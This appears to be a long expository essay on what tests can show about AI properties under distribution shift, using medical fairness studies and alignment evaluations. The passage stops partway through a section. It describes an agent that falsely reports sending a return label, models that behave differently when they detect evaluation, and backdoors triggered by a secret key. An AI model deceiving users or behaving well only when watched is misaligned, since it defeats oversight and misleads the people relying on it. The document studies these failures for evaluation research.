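# What Failures of Fairness Under Distribution Shift Show About Verifying AI Properties

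## What it means to verify a property of an AI system

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues tested a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs (*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, 2022). The model's accuracy varied between age groups by about one percentage point among patients in the United States and by nearly 13 points among patients in Colombia.

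Verifying a property of an AI system means giving evidence that the system has it. Mathematical proof would be stronger but is rarely available. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can yet give a quantitative guarantee that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from tests, which are run on particular patients or prompts at a particular time. Anyone who relies on a test result under other conditions is inferring that the property still holds there. Fairness researchers have seen this inference fail when they measured systems under both the original and the new conditions. People who work on alignment, roughly the match between what a system does and what its developers and users intend, rely on the same inference but have fewer ways to check it.

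### What a held-out test promises

A diagnostic model learns from past cases, each with some inputs (a photograph, the patient's age) and an outcome (the diagnosis a doctor recorded). A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes. A good fit to these cases is little evidence that the model will predict new ones well, because a large enough model can memorise its training data. So developers hold some cases back from training, usually at random, and score the finished model on those.

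The random choice is what gives the score its meaning. Training cases and held-out cases then come from the same distribution, that is, the same population of inputs and outcomes, and future cases will too if nothing about the population changes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Write P for that distribution, f for the model, X for the inputs, Y for the true outcome and ℓ for a penalty on wrong predictions. The test estimates the average penalty:

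R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], with cases (X, Y) from P

If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, R(f) is just the error rate.

This contract covers only average accuracy, which can be high even when a model does badly on a small group. A model that is right 97 percent of the time for nine-tenths of patients and 77 percent of the time for the rest scores 95 percent overall. Testers who care about the smaller group have to split the test data and score each part, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stratified evaluation. Each part contains less data, so its score is less precise. With 200 patients in a group and accuracy near 88 percent, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between groups may be noise.

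Testing more patients would shrink that error, but the contract would still cover only cases from P. From ten thousand extra test cases at the same hospital, the tester would learn nothing about how the system performs at the hospital across the border.

### How the place of use can differ from the place of testing

The source is the setting where developers build and test a model, and the target is the setting where people use it. A distribution shift is any difference between the two settings' data distributions. A case is in distribution if it resembles the training data and out of distribution if it comes from another population.

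It helps to ask which part of the data has changed. Let A stand for a patient's group, such as age band or sex. In diagnosis, age affects which diseases people get, and age and disease together affect what a photograph looks like, so the full distribution splits into three factors:

P(A, Y, X) = P(A) · P(Y | A) · P(X | A, Y)

Schrouff and colleagues name a component of shift for each factor. A demographic shift changes P(A), the makeup of the population, as when the second clinic has older patients. A covariate shift changes P(X | A, Y), what the inputs look like for the same kind of patient with the same disease, perhaps because the clinic uses another camera. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "covariate shift" often has the narrower meaning that only the distribution of inputs changes.) A label shift changes P(Y | A), how common each outcome is within a group.

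Label shift can mean either that a disease is more common in the target setting or that doctors there assign the label by a different rule. For example, they may confirm the disease by biopsy, while doctors in the source setting judged by eye. In the second case, the model's predictions might be no less medically sound but still score worse against the recorded labels.

The split also depends on the task. When the inputs cause the outcome, as when a model uses risk factors to predict a later illness, the joint distribution splits naturally into P(A), P(X | A) and P(Y | A, X). A label shift then means that the same risk factors lead to illness more or less often than before.

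Moving an AI system to a new setting often changes several factors at once, which is called a compound shift. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new imaging device, which can change all three factors: it produces different images, it may be easier for some groups to access than others, and its patients may be healthier or sicker than earlier ones. The same breakdown applies loosely to a chat assistant, since its users, the prompts and files they give it, and what counts as a correct answer can all change.

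### Measuring a fairness gap

A fairness gap is the difference between groups on a chosen measure, and the choice matters a good deal. In a hypothetical clinic, a model flags patients as ill or clears them.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Ill, missed | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy, flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Healthy, cleared | 810 | 630 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

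The simplest measure is the gap in accuracy. The model is correct for 890 of the younger patients and 870 of the older ones, so its accuracy is 89 percent and 87 percent, a gap of 2 points.

Demographic parity asks for equal rates of positive predictions. With Ŷ for the model's prediction, and 1 for "ill", the condition for two groups is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Here the model flags 170 younger patients (17 percent) and 310 older ones (31 percent), a gap of 14 percentage points. With more than two groups, the gap is usually the highest rate minus the lowest.

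Equalized odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It asks for equal rates among people with the same true outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate (y = 1) and the same false positive rate (y = 0). The model catches 80 of 100 ill younger patients and 240 of 300 ill older ones, or 80 percent in both groups. It wrongly flags 90 of 900 healthy younger patients and 70 of 700 healthy older ones, or 10 percent in both. The equalized odds gap is therefore zero.

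So the same model, on the same patients, satisfies equalized odds exactly but misses demographic parity by 14 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for two reasons. First, it rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' true rates differ. In this clinic, a perfect predictor would flag 10 percent of the younger patients and 30 percent of the older ones. Second, it allows careful selection in one group and careless selection in another, as long as the percentages match. Equalized odds always allows the perfect predictor, but it relies on the recorded outcomes. If doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, their mistake carries over into the check.

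### Alignment properties and how developers test for them

Alignment is harder to define than an error rate. Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society at large. Whose intentions count depends on the context. Misalignment in this sense is a propensity, which is what a system usually does, and verifying it takes different evidence from verifying a capability, which is what a system can do at all. A single success shows that a model can write a working computer virus, but a single honest report shows almost nothing about how often the model reports honestly.

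One alignment property is not deceiving users about what the system has done. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this property in agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools, in a simulated set of everyday applications. In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet bought on Amazon and forward the email with the return label to a friend. The forwarding failed because the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the failure. Another created a text file with the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable return label. The second agent received a higher score for completing the task.

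To catch such cases, Zhang and colleagues have a second language model compare the agent's report with the log of what the agent had seen and done by that point. False claims, omissions of known facts that the user needed, and evasive wording about known problems all count as deception, but an honest account of a failure does not. This procedure works without determining what the agent intended, or whether it intended anything.

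*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,532 tasks in two versions with the same facts, materials and tools. The neutral version makes routine demands, while the induced version adds a threat, a reward, a gap in the checking or a conflicting instruction. A language model again acts as judge, and it agreed with human annotators' pooled verdict in 97 percent of a sample of 100 cases.

Both are stress tests, evaluations on inputs chosen to probe one required behaviour. The tests that companies run before a release are often stress tests too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes the usual suite as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts that testers picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts are good for finding failures but a poor guide to how often failures will happen,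 because they aren't a sample of the traffic the model will meet.

### A model's behaviour and a rate in a population

A trained model is a fixed function until somebody updates it. The skin classifier returns the same answer for the same photograph and age in any country. A language model's replies vary from run to run, but at fixed settings its probabilities for each reply to a given prompt stay the same. Statements about the function therefore hold wherever the model is used. But almost everything that testers report is a rate, which also depends on the population.

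Suppose the invented clinic lends its model, with the weights unchanged, to a second clinic where 600 of every 1,000 older patients are ill instead of 300, and nothing else differs. The model still flags 80 percent of ill patients and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy ones. Of every 1,000 older patients, it now flags 520 and classifies 840 correctly. The demographic parity gap therefore rises from 14 points to 35, and the accuracy gap from 2 points to 5.

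Equalized odds still holds after that move, but only because the example assumes that the ill patients at both clinics are alike. If older people came to the second clinic earlier, with fainter signs of disease, the model might catch 60 percent of those who were ill, and the groups' true positive rates would differ by 20 points. Hardt and colleagues call all such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome, and not on how the model makes its predictions. They are therefore easy to check using only the eight counts in the table. But because that distribution depends on both the model and the population, each measure describes the two together.

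Deception rates also depend on the condition under which a model is tested. Xu and colleagues write the rate as p(M, c), the share of runs that the judge labels deceptive when model M works under condition c. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, deceived in 9 percent of neutral tool-use tasks and in 83 percent of long tasks with an inducement.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' judge found no deception in the 472 runs of Opus 5 on which it reached a verdict, although every task had some pressure built in. Part of the disagreement must come from definitions and judges, since Xu and colleagues also count misleading actions, such as gaming the tests in a coding task, and the two teams used different language models as judges. But the ranking of the models also changes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 15 percent of its runs in *AgentDecept*, far more than Opus 5, but under the inducements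 of *DecepEval* it deceived less than Opus 5 in coding (32 percent against 64) and in long tasks (48 percent against 83). A uniformly stricter judge would not produce that reversal. Which model is more honest therefore depends on the tasks and the definition used.

Even with no deceptive reports in 472 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6 percent at 95 percent confidence, assuming the runs were independent draws from a single population of tasks. At that rate, a system that handled a million such tasks would produce about 6,000 deceptive reports. The claim that a model never deceives is different in kind, because it is about the function the model computes on every possible input. No number of clean runs can establish that claim, though a single deceptive one would refute it.

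### From one setting to another

A hospital or an AI company needs to know how the model it deploys will behave with its own users and tasks. So does anyone who writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They usually have a rate measured under different conditions. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between the two the evaluation gap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures before partly restoring it.

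Fairness failures are useful for studying what passing a test in one setting shows about another, because they can be measured. Fairness measures have exact definitions, hospitals record outcomes, and researchers can often get labelled data from a second site, so they can quantify a property's failure to carry over. Williams and colleagues note that language models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently. A skin classifier has no way to tell a test from a clinic, so when its fairness fails to carry over, the cause must be more ordinary.

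Fairness failures could make other properties look less reliable than they are, because a gap between groups may be unusually fragile. It stays at zero only if performance in every group changes by the same amount. Alignment also has failures with no clear counterpart in a table of error rates, such as goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues an aim other than the intended one.

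## Theory: when a verified property carries over to new conditions

A fairness gap measured at one hospital will be the same at another if the parts of the data distribution it depends on are the same at both. Each fairness measure depends on different parts, so we can work out in advance which changes in the data will leave a result the same and, sometimes, how much a change of limited size could alter the gap. The same kind of mathematics applies to tests for harmful or deceptive behaviour, but the guarantees are much weaker, mainly because nobody can say how much the inputs in deployment will differ from those in the tests.

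### Conditions for a measure to stay the same

Let S be the setting (0 for the source, 1 for the target), V the model's inputs, such as a photograph and the patient's age, and Y the outcome. The expression Y ⊥ S | V means that the outcome is independent of the setting given the inputs, so once we know V, learning which hospital the patient attended tells us nothing more about Y. Schrouff and colleagues give a condition of this kind for each of three measures.

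For accuracy, the condition is

Y ⊥ S | V

In words, patients who look alike to the model are equally likely to have the disease in both settings. The model's chance of being wrong about any particular input is then the same in both. Its overall accuracy can still change, because the target setting may contain more of the inputs it often gets wrong. For example, a clinic that takes more blurry photographs will get worse results even if each one is no harder to read than before.

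For the demographic parity gap, it is

V ⊥ S | A

Within each group, the inputs must have the same distribution in both settings, so that the model flags the same share of the group. This condition doesn't involve true outcomes, so the parity gap would stay the same if doctors changed how they assign the labels.

For the equalized odds gap, it is

V ⊥ S | Y, A

Within each group, the model's inputs for ill patients must have the same distribution in both settings, and so must its inputs for healthy patients. The numbers of ill and healthy patients can differ.

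If only the sizes of the groups change, demographic parity and equalized odds both carry over. If a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same as before, equalized odds carries over and demographic parity usually does not, as in the earlier example of the two clinics. If the camera changes, both properties may fail. Compound shifts can break all three conditions at once, as Schrouff and colleagues found with the skin photographs.

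These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a model that flags nobody has no gap between groups under any distribution, and the effects of two changes can cancel out. Developers can sometimes build a model using only inputs that satisfy the conditions. But Schrouff and colleagues point out that this is impossible when the distribution of outcomes shifts directly, and that a compound shift may leave no usable inputs. The conditions also concern the target distribution, so nobody can check them without some data from it.

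### One model and two different shifts

Suppose a model detects 90 percent of severe cases of a disease and 50 percent of mild ones, and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy people. These rates are the same for two groups of patients. In the source, 20 percent of each group are ill and 75 percent of the ill have a severe case. The true positive rate in both groups is therefore

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

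The false positive rates are equal too, so equalized odds holds exactly.

Now suppose the hospital lends the model to a second hospital, where group 1 is the same but group 2 differs in one respect. In one version of the example, only 25 percent of group 2's cases are severe. In the other, the severity mix is unchanged but the disease is twice as common in group 2.

| | Source (both groups) | Group 2, milder cases | Group 2, more cases |
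|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are ill | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of cases that are severe | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictions | 24% | 20% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 84% | 86% |

With milder cases, the model misses 40 percent of ill patients in group 2 and 20 percent in group 1, which violates equalized odds by 20 percentage points. With more cases, equalized odds still holds, but the model flags 38 percent of group 2 and 24 percent of group 1, a parity gap of 14 percentage points. Neither the model nor its detection rate for any kind of patient changed in either scenario.

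A hospital that monitored only accuracy would see gaps of 4 and 2 points. It might reasonably dismiss both, even though the rate of missed disease in group 2 has doubled in the first version.

Equalized odds fails in that version because the label "ill" covers two kinds of patient whose inputs to the model differ. When the mix changes, ill patients in group 2 have a different distribution of inputs than in the source, so V ⊥ S | Y, A is false. In Schrouff and colleagues' terms, this is a covariate shift, even though the hospital may use the same camera and diagnostic rules. If the records contain only "ill" and "healthy", there is no sign in the source data that the gap could open.

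When the disease becomes more common, Y ⊥ S | V fails instead, because the same photograph is now stronger evidence of disease. In the source, 67 percent of the people the model flags are ill, compared with 84 percent in group 2 at the new hospital. The condition for equalized odds is unaffected.

### Bounds when the shift has a known size

The conditions above give a yes or no answer, but in practice something will usually have changed a little. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) bounds how large a fairness gap could become if an adversary chose the target from all distributions within a stated distance of the source. If the gap can grow by at most L for each unit of distance, and the distance is at most B, then the gap in the target is at most the gap in the source plus L × B. It is hard to find an L and a measure of distance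 that can be calculated in practice.

For demographic parity between two groups, Chen and colleagues do this for a label shift that leaves the cases themselves looking the same:

gap in target ≤ gap in source + Σ B_g · | TPR_g − FPR_g |

The sum is over the groups. B_g is the most that the share of positive outcomes in group g can change, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the example, only group 2's share changes, by 20 points, so the bound is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.14, which equals the gap that appeared.

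The formula holds because replacing a healthy person with an ill one raises the chance of a flag from 10 percent to 80 percent, so each extra ill person adds 0.7 of a flag on average. A change in prevalence therefore disturbs parity more when the model is more accurate. A model that flagged people at random would have equal true and false positive rates, so a change in prevalence would not affect its parity. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and guarantees that fairness will transfer.

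The bound was exact here because only one group's prevalence changed. If prevalence had risen by 20 points in both groups, the bound would have been 28 points and the real gap zero, because the formula ignores the direction of each change.

Chen and colleagues also treat covariate shift in its narrower sense, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome given the inputs does not. Let w_g(x) be how many times as common input x is among group g in the target as in the source, and β_g the share of the group that the model flags in the source. Then

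gap in target ≤ gap in source + Σ √( β_g (1 − β_g) · Var(w_g) )

If the two settings have identical inputs, every weight is 1, so the variance is zero and the gap cannot grow. If the model flags 24 percent of a group and the weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, that group can add about 13 points to the gap. This possible increase is largest when the model flags half the group.

Chen and colleagues tested whether such bounds are useful on US census data covering about 1.6 million people. Their models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the groups were defined by sex. For models trained on a state's 2014 data and applied to its 2018 data, the label-shift bound exceeded the real change in the parity gap but was of the same order of magnitude. For models trained in one state and applied in another, the covariate-shift bound on parity was useful only at some decision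 thresholds. These results are fairly encouraging, because the data satisfied neither assumption exactly.

However, the user must know which kind of shift will occur and put an upper limit on its size for each group before seeing labelled data from the target. The user also cannot simply add the two formulas to cover a compound shift. Chen and colleagues note that this would require information about the intermediate distributions, meaning what the data would look like after one change and before the other.

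Neither formula covers the milder cases in the example. These cases change what ill patients look like, which rules out a label shift, and how likely a borderline photograph is to show disease, which rules out a covariate shift in the narrow sense. A single unrecorded difference between patients is therefore enough to make both formulas inapplicable.

### Guarantees when only group shares change

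Stronger guarantees are available when the relative sizes of groups in a population change but the people within each group stay the same. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, consider a model that predicts students' success at university from their entrance exams. The attribute whose distribution changes may differ from the one used to define fairness. For example, the university may want the model to be fair to women and men while the racial makeup of its applicants changes. The error rate for women is an average over women of different races, so if the model does better on some of them than on others, a change in their racial mix can change that average.

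Their method, Shifty, corrects for the change by reweighting the test data. If a subgroup will be twice as common after deployment, each of its members in the test data counts twice as much. The algorithm uses the reweighted data to calculate an upper confidence limit on unfairness in the new population. It returns the model if this limit is acceptable and "no solution found" otherwise. If the developer knows the future shares only as ranges, say 30 to 50 percent, the algorithm searches those ranges for the least favourable combination and applies the test to it.

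Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on census records and on data from Brazilian universities. Shifty's models met their fairness requirements after the shift, while models from earlier methods sometimes broke them, including models from methods that offered guarantees for an unchanged population. However, the researchers produced the shifts by resampling a fixed population, which ensured that Shifty's assumption that nothing changes within a subgroup was true. The experiments show that the method works when its assumption holds, but not how often the assumption holds outside the experiments.

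Reweighting would also have handled the milder cases, but only if the records had included severity. With that information, a hospital that knew between 25 and 75 percent of group 2's cases would be severe could have computed a worst-case true positive rate of 60 percent from source data alone.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, remove the need to state any ranges. They define a fair model as one whose overall behaviour stays stable as the shares of the groups vary. Write π for group 1's share of the population, and r₀ and r₁ for the rates at which the model gives positive predictions in groups 0 and 1. The overall rate is

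r₀ + π (r₁ − r₀)

In their example, the model gives a positive prediction to 80 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1. As the population changes from all group 0 to all group 1, the overall rate of positive predictions falls from 80 to 40 percent. This drop of 40 percentage points is the largest possible change, and it equals the demographic parity gap. A developer who makes the gap small therefore also limits how much the overall rate can change, whatever the mix of groups, without having to know the mix.

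This again requires an assumption about what stays fixed. For demographic parity, Taturyan and colleagues assume that the distribution of inputs and outcomes within each group stays the same. For equal true positive rates, they need only the distribution of inputs given the group and the outcome to stay the same, but the milder cases change that distribution.

### Variables that nobody recorded

Severity in the example is an omitted variable because it affects the model's errors, differs between the settings, and is missing from the data. Such variables are common in text. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) consider a developer with labelled texts from the source and unlabelled texts from the target. The usual correction is to give more weight to source texts that resemble those in the target. But the developer's software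 compares numerical representations of the texts, which lose some details a human reader would notice. It also has no access to facts outside the text, such as who wrote it. If the lost details or outside facts differ between source and target, the corrected estimate will still be wrong.

Lin and colleagues put a limit on how wrong. With slightly simplified notation, the worst average loss in the target is

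reweighted estimate + c · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The developer can calculate σ and ν. σ is large when the recorded variables predict the model's errors poorly, and ν is large when the source needs very uneven weights to resemble the target. The other terms describe the omitted variables. C_Y measures how much they would improve the prediction of errors, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and c, which is at most 1, measures how closely these two effects are correlated.

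Developers cannot learn C_Y, C_D or c from source data and unlabelled target text, however much they have. Lin and colleagues suggest judging which values are plausible by comparison with variables that the developer does have. The possible error depends heavily on this judgement. If σ is 0.3, ν is 1.2 and c is 1, the loss could exceed the estimate by 0.09 when C_Y and C_D are both 0.5, and by 0.36 when both are 1. With some labelled data from the target, a developer can run the calculation backwards and infer how strong the omitted variables must have been.

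Lin and colleagues make two further assumptions. The first is that the model's loss has the same relation to the full set of relevant variables, observed or not, in both settings. The second is overlap, meaning that anything that can occur in the target has some chance of occurring in the source. Their bound is also for average loss, so to bound a fairness gap, a developer would have to apply it to each group and consider the least favourable combination.

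### What a clean safety test rules out

Overlap is a mild assumption for patients at two ordinary hospitals, but it is much harder to defend for a language model that anyone can ask anything. Safety testers also tend to look for rare failures, so they typically find none.

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. This "rule of three" also gave the earlier limit for Claude Opus 5. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. If 520 prompts produce no harmful replies, the limit is 0.57 percent. If 2,100 prompts produce none, it is 0.14 percent.

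The trials have to be independent, but testers often write families of prompts from one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, the prompts provide only about 29 percent as much information as the same number of independent prompts. 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 2 percent.

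All these limits apply to inputs drawn from the test distribution. Kaur shows that they imply no limit for deployment unless the tester adds an assumption linking the test distribution to deployment, because the model might fail on a kind of input that the test almost never includes but users often send.

The simplest link is a cap on how much more common any input can become. Write P for the test distribution and Q for the distribution in deployment, and suppose that no input is more than ρ times as likely under Q as under P. Every failing input then contributes at most ρ times as much to the failure rate as it did in the test, so

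failure rate in deployment ≤ ρ · 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, the limit on the test distribution is 0.1 percent. If ρ is 20, the limit in deployment is 2 percent, and the testers would need 60,000 clean trials to bring it down to 0.1 percent.

Inputs that the test cannot produce have an infinite ratio, and no number of trials bounds the failure rate on them. If they make up a share u of real use, the best available limit on the overall rate is u + ρ · 3/n, where ρ now covers only the remaining inputs. If a company tests a chat assistant only in English and 5 percent of conversations are in other languages, its limit never gets below 5 percent, however many English prompts it tries. The assistant may behave well in Portuguese, but the English tests are evidence of that only under a further assumption about how behaviour in one language relates to behaviour in another.

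Nobody can calculate ρ for natural language, but Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the collections were over three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. Kaur acknowledges that the prompts may still be close to what real attackers send, as they are meant to be.

Oversampling dangerous requests can even help. If the model fails only on requests that testers draw 100 times as often as users send them, the ratio for those requests is 1/100 and the limit falls to 0.03/n. But the testers must be right that the model fails on no other requests.

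Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, approaches the problem from the other side and asks how wrong an estimate of deployment risk must be. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose tests contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it always snows. Let ε be the share of test drives with snow, δ the share of the owner's drives with snow, m the number of test drives, and L how much worse an unsafe car does in snow than elsewhere. For any method of estimating risk from the test drives, the average error for either a safe car or an unsafe one is at least

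(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

The proof compares two cars that behave identically except in snow, where only one is safe. Suppose one test drive in 10,000 has snow and the company runs 1,000 test drives. About 90 percent of the time, none of the drives has snow, and the company can't tell the two cars apart from their logs. Any estimate it makes from such logs must be badly wrong for at least one car. If the owner always drives in snow and the unsafe car always fails there, the formula gives an average error of at least 23 percentage points.

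The cap on input ratios leads to the same conclusion. Snow is 10,000 times as common for this owner as in the tests, so ρ · 3/n is 30, or 3,000 percent, which rules out nothing. Srivastava calculates that a tester needs 2,996 tests to have a 95 percent chance of meeting a condition that occurs once in 1,000 tests, which is about what the rule of three gives.

Testers who suspect that snow causes failures can test for it, but they can only test conditions they can think of and reproduce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Srivastava also constructs a model that fails on every input prepared with a secret key, while a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding a failure.

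### Two policies that no test can separate

A more general result follows when the tests contain no snow at all. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of inputs and earlier actions. Suppose two policies give the same probabilities after every history that a tester can produce, but differ after some other history. The probability of any test transcript is the product of the tester's chance of choosing the first input, the policy's chance of taking the action that follows, the tester's chance of choosing the next input given that action, and so on. The tester's factors are the same for both policies, and by assumption so are the policies' factors, so each possible transcript has the same probability under both.

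Any verdict that depends only on the transcript must then be equally likely for both. Cleverer scoring, adapting to earlier replies, or repeating the procedure doesn't change this. Only new kinds of input, or evidence other than behaviour, could distinguish the two.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this to alignment. Its theorem assumes that the tester observes a limited set of histories, that policies may respond to cues about whether they are being tested, and that two policies behave the same on the tested histories but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test can establish which of the two a system has. Passing shows that the system has one of the policies that comply under the test conditions, and some of these may not comply elsewhere.

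In the paper's small grid world, for example, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. An agent that avoids lava and an agent that follows guardrails can produce the same results in every test. Without the guardrails, the second agent may walk into the lava.

Santos-Grueiro distinguishes this kind of fragility from strategic dependence, in which a system uses the cue to pursue different objectives in different settings. The theorem covers both because they look identical during the test, so it applies to skin classifiers as well as language models. As an existence proof, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model's behaviour diverged when prompts conveyed the same intent only implicitly.

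How far behaviour can diverge depends on how well a system's observations distinguish testing from deployment. If I is the information, in natural-log units, that these observations carry about the setting, then Santos-Grueiro derives

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2I)

where the difference is the largest gap in the probability of any set of actions. With no information, behaviour must be the same in both settings. But the permitted difference grows quickly: when I is 0.005, less than a hundredth of a bit, it is already 10 percentage points. The relevant observations include every ordinary difference in the inputs, such as snow or missing guardrails, as well as signs that somebody is running a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a related limit from the information in a model's internal representations, and finds that training models to discard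 it reduces such failures without guaranteeing their absence.

### Whether the worst case is likely

Some bad policy would pass every test, but this does not make it likely that training has produced one. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, recall the old example that every sunrise so far is logically compatible with there being none tomorrow. Anyone who dismissed clean safety tests only because some bad policy would pass them would also have to dismiss all learning from experience.

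Kaur makes a related reply with numbers. Suppose a model's rate of harmful replies is either 1 percent or 0.5 percent. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful replies, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same result raises the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Clean tests are therefore good evidence about common failures and poor evidence about rare ones. This describes their value better than saying that tests prove nothing, though it too concerns the test distribution.

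*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the point about likelihood into a formal safety argument for an AI system that only makes predictions. The argument covers harms that would require many coordinated departures from accurate prediction, which are unlikely to arise together by chance. If a harmful outcome needed 20 errors, each with an independent probability of one in ten, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. Dangerous predictors would then be a tiny fraction of those that training could produce. The argument also requires that training does not systematically favour that fraction. The probabilities cannot simply be multiplied if one cause produces all 20 errors.

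The disagreement is about whether training does push that way. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes the worst case as an "attractor". The paper studies probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity, and proposes that training for coherence removes the internal conflicts a probe could pick up. It cites experiments in which models became misaligned in covert or context-dependent ways. These results fit the hypothesis. They don't establish that ordinary training usually leads to the worst case, but they make it hard to assume, without evidence, that it never does.

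Counting policies is not enough to determine whether a verified property carries over to new conditions. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that takes one of 19 inputs and returns one of 19 values. Suppose someone observes that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and wants to predict its output for 0. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these observations, and exactly one in 19 of them returns any given value for 0. If every function is equally credible, the observations do not help predict that output. Predicting it requires treating some functions as more plausible than others before seeing the data, which is called an inductive bias.

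So neither side can base its argument on how many policies would pass a test and then misbehave. A claim that dangerous policies are rare has to be about how often a particular training procedure produces them. Even if earlier models behaved well after release, the claim still depends on training being biased toward safe policies, because predicting the next model's behavior from that record also means generalizing from observed cases to unobserved ones.

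Ebtekar and colleagues favour a bias towards short programs, where length depends on what information is already available. In the grid world, this bias does not reliably favour avoiding lava. A policy of always avoiding lava is shorter than one of avoiding it only during tests, so the bias counts against the second policy. But if a system already represents the difference between tests and real use, the second policy is only slightly longer. "Follow the guardrails" may also be shorter than "avoid lava".

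## Field data: fair medical models moved to other hospitals

The conditions under which a fairness result carries over are exact, but they don't show how often real hospitals meet them. To learn that, researchers have to take a model that was fair in one place and measure its fairness in another. Two studies from before 2025 did this in detail, and in both, fairness in the original setting poorly predicted fairness in the new one. Later work has mostly supported that finding but casts doubt on the remedy one of the studies proposed.

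### A skin model in the United States and Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues trained their skin model on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. Each case contained one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. The model ranked 26 common conditions and an "other" category, and was counted as correct if the recorded condition was among its top three. The researchers trained ten copies of the model from different random starting points, tested them on another 1,924 US cases and 1,843 cases from Colombia, and averaged the results.

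| Age | Accuracy, United States | Accuracy, Colombia | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | −6.7 |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | −8.2 |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | −14.2 |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | −18.9 |

The largest accuracy gap between age groups rose from 1.05 percentage points in the US to 12.86 in Colombia. Accuracy was lower in Colombia for every group, but it fell almost three times as much for the oldest patients as for the youngest. Sampling error can't account for this, because the Colombian data included 314 patients aged 18 to 29 and 226 aged 65 or over, which gives the difference between those groups a standard error of about 4 points. The US gap is imprecise because only 194 of the test patients were 65 or over. The true gap there could have been 5 or 6 points, which is still less than half the gap in Colombia.

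Other fairness results changed little in the same move. The gap between women and men was 1.2 points in the United States and 0.8 in Colombia. The gap between skin types was 6 points in the United States and 5.5 in Colombia, though few patients had the darkest skin. The training data covered only adults, but the model was right for 85 percent of the 544 Colombian patients who were children, a higher share than for any adult group there. A developer guessing beforehand which group the model would do worst on might well have picked the children, because they were least like the patients in the training data.

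Schrouff and colleagues tried the model on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand and found a gap of 21 points between the youngest and oldest adults.

### Finding out which parts of the data had shifted

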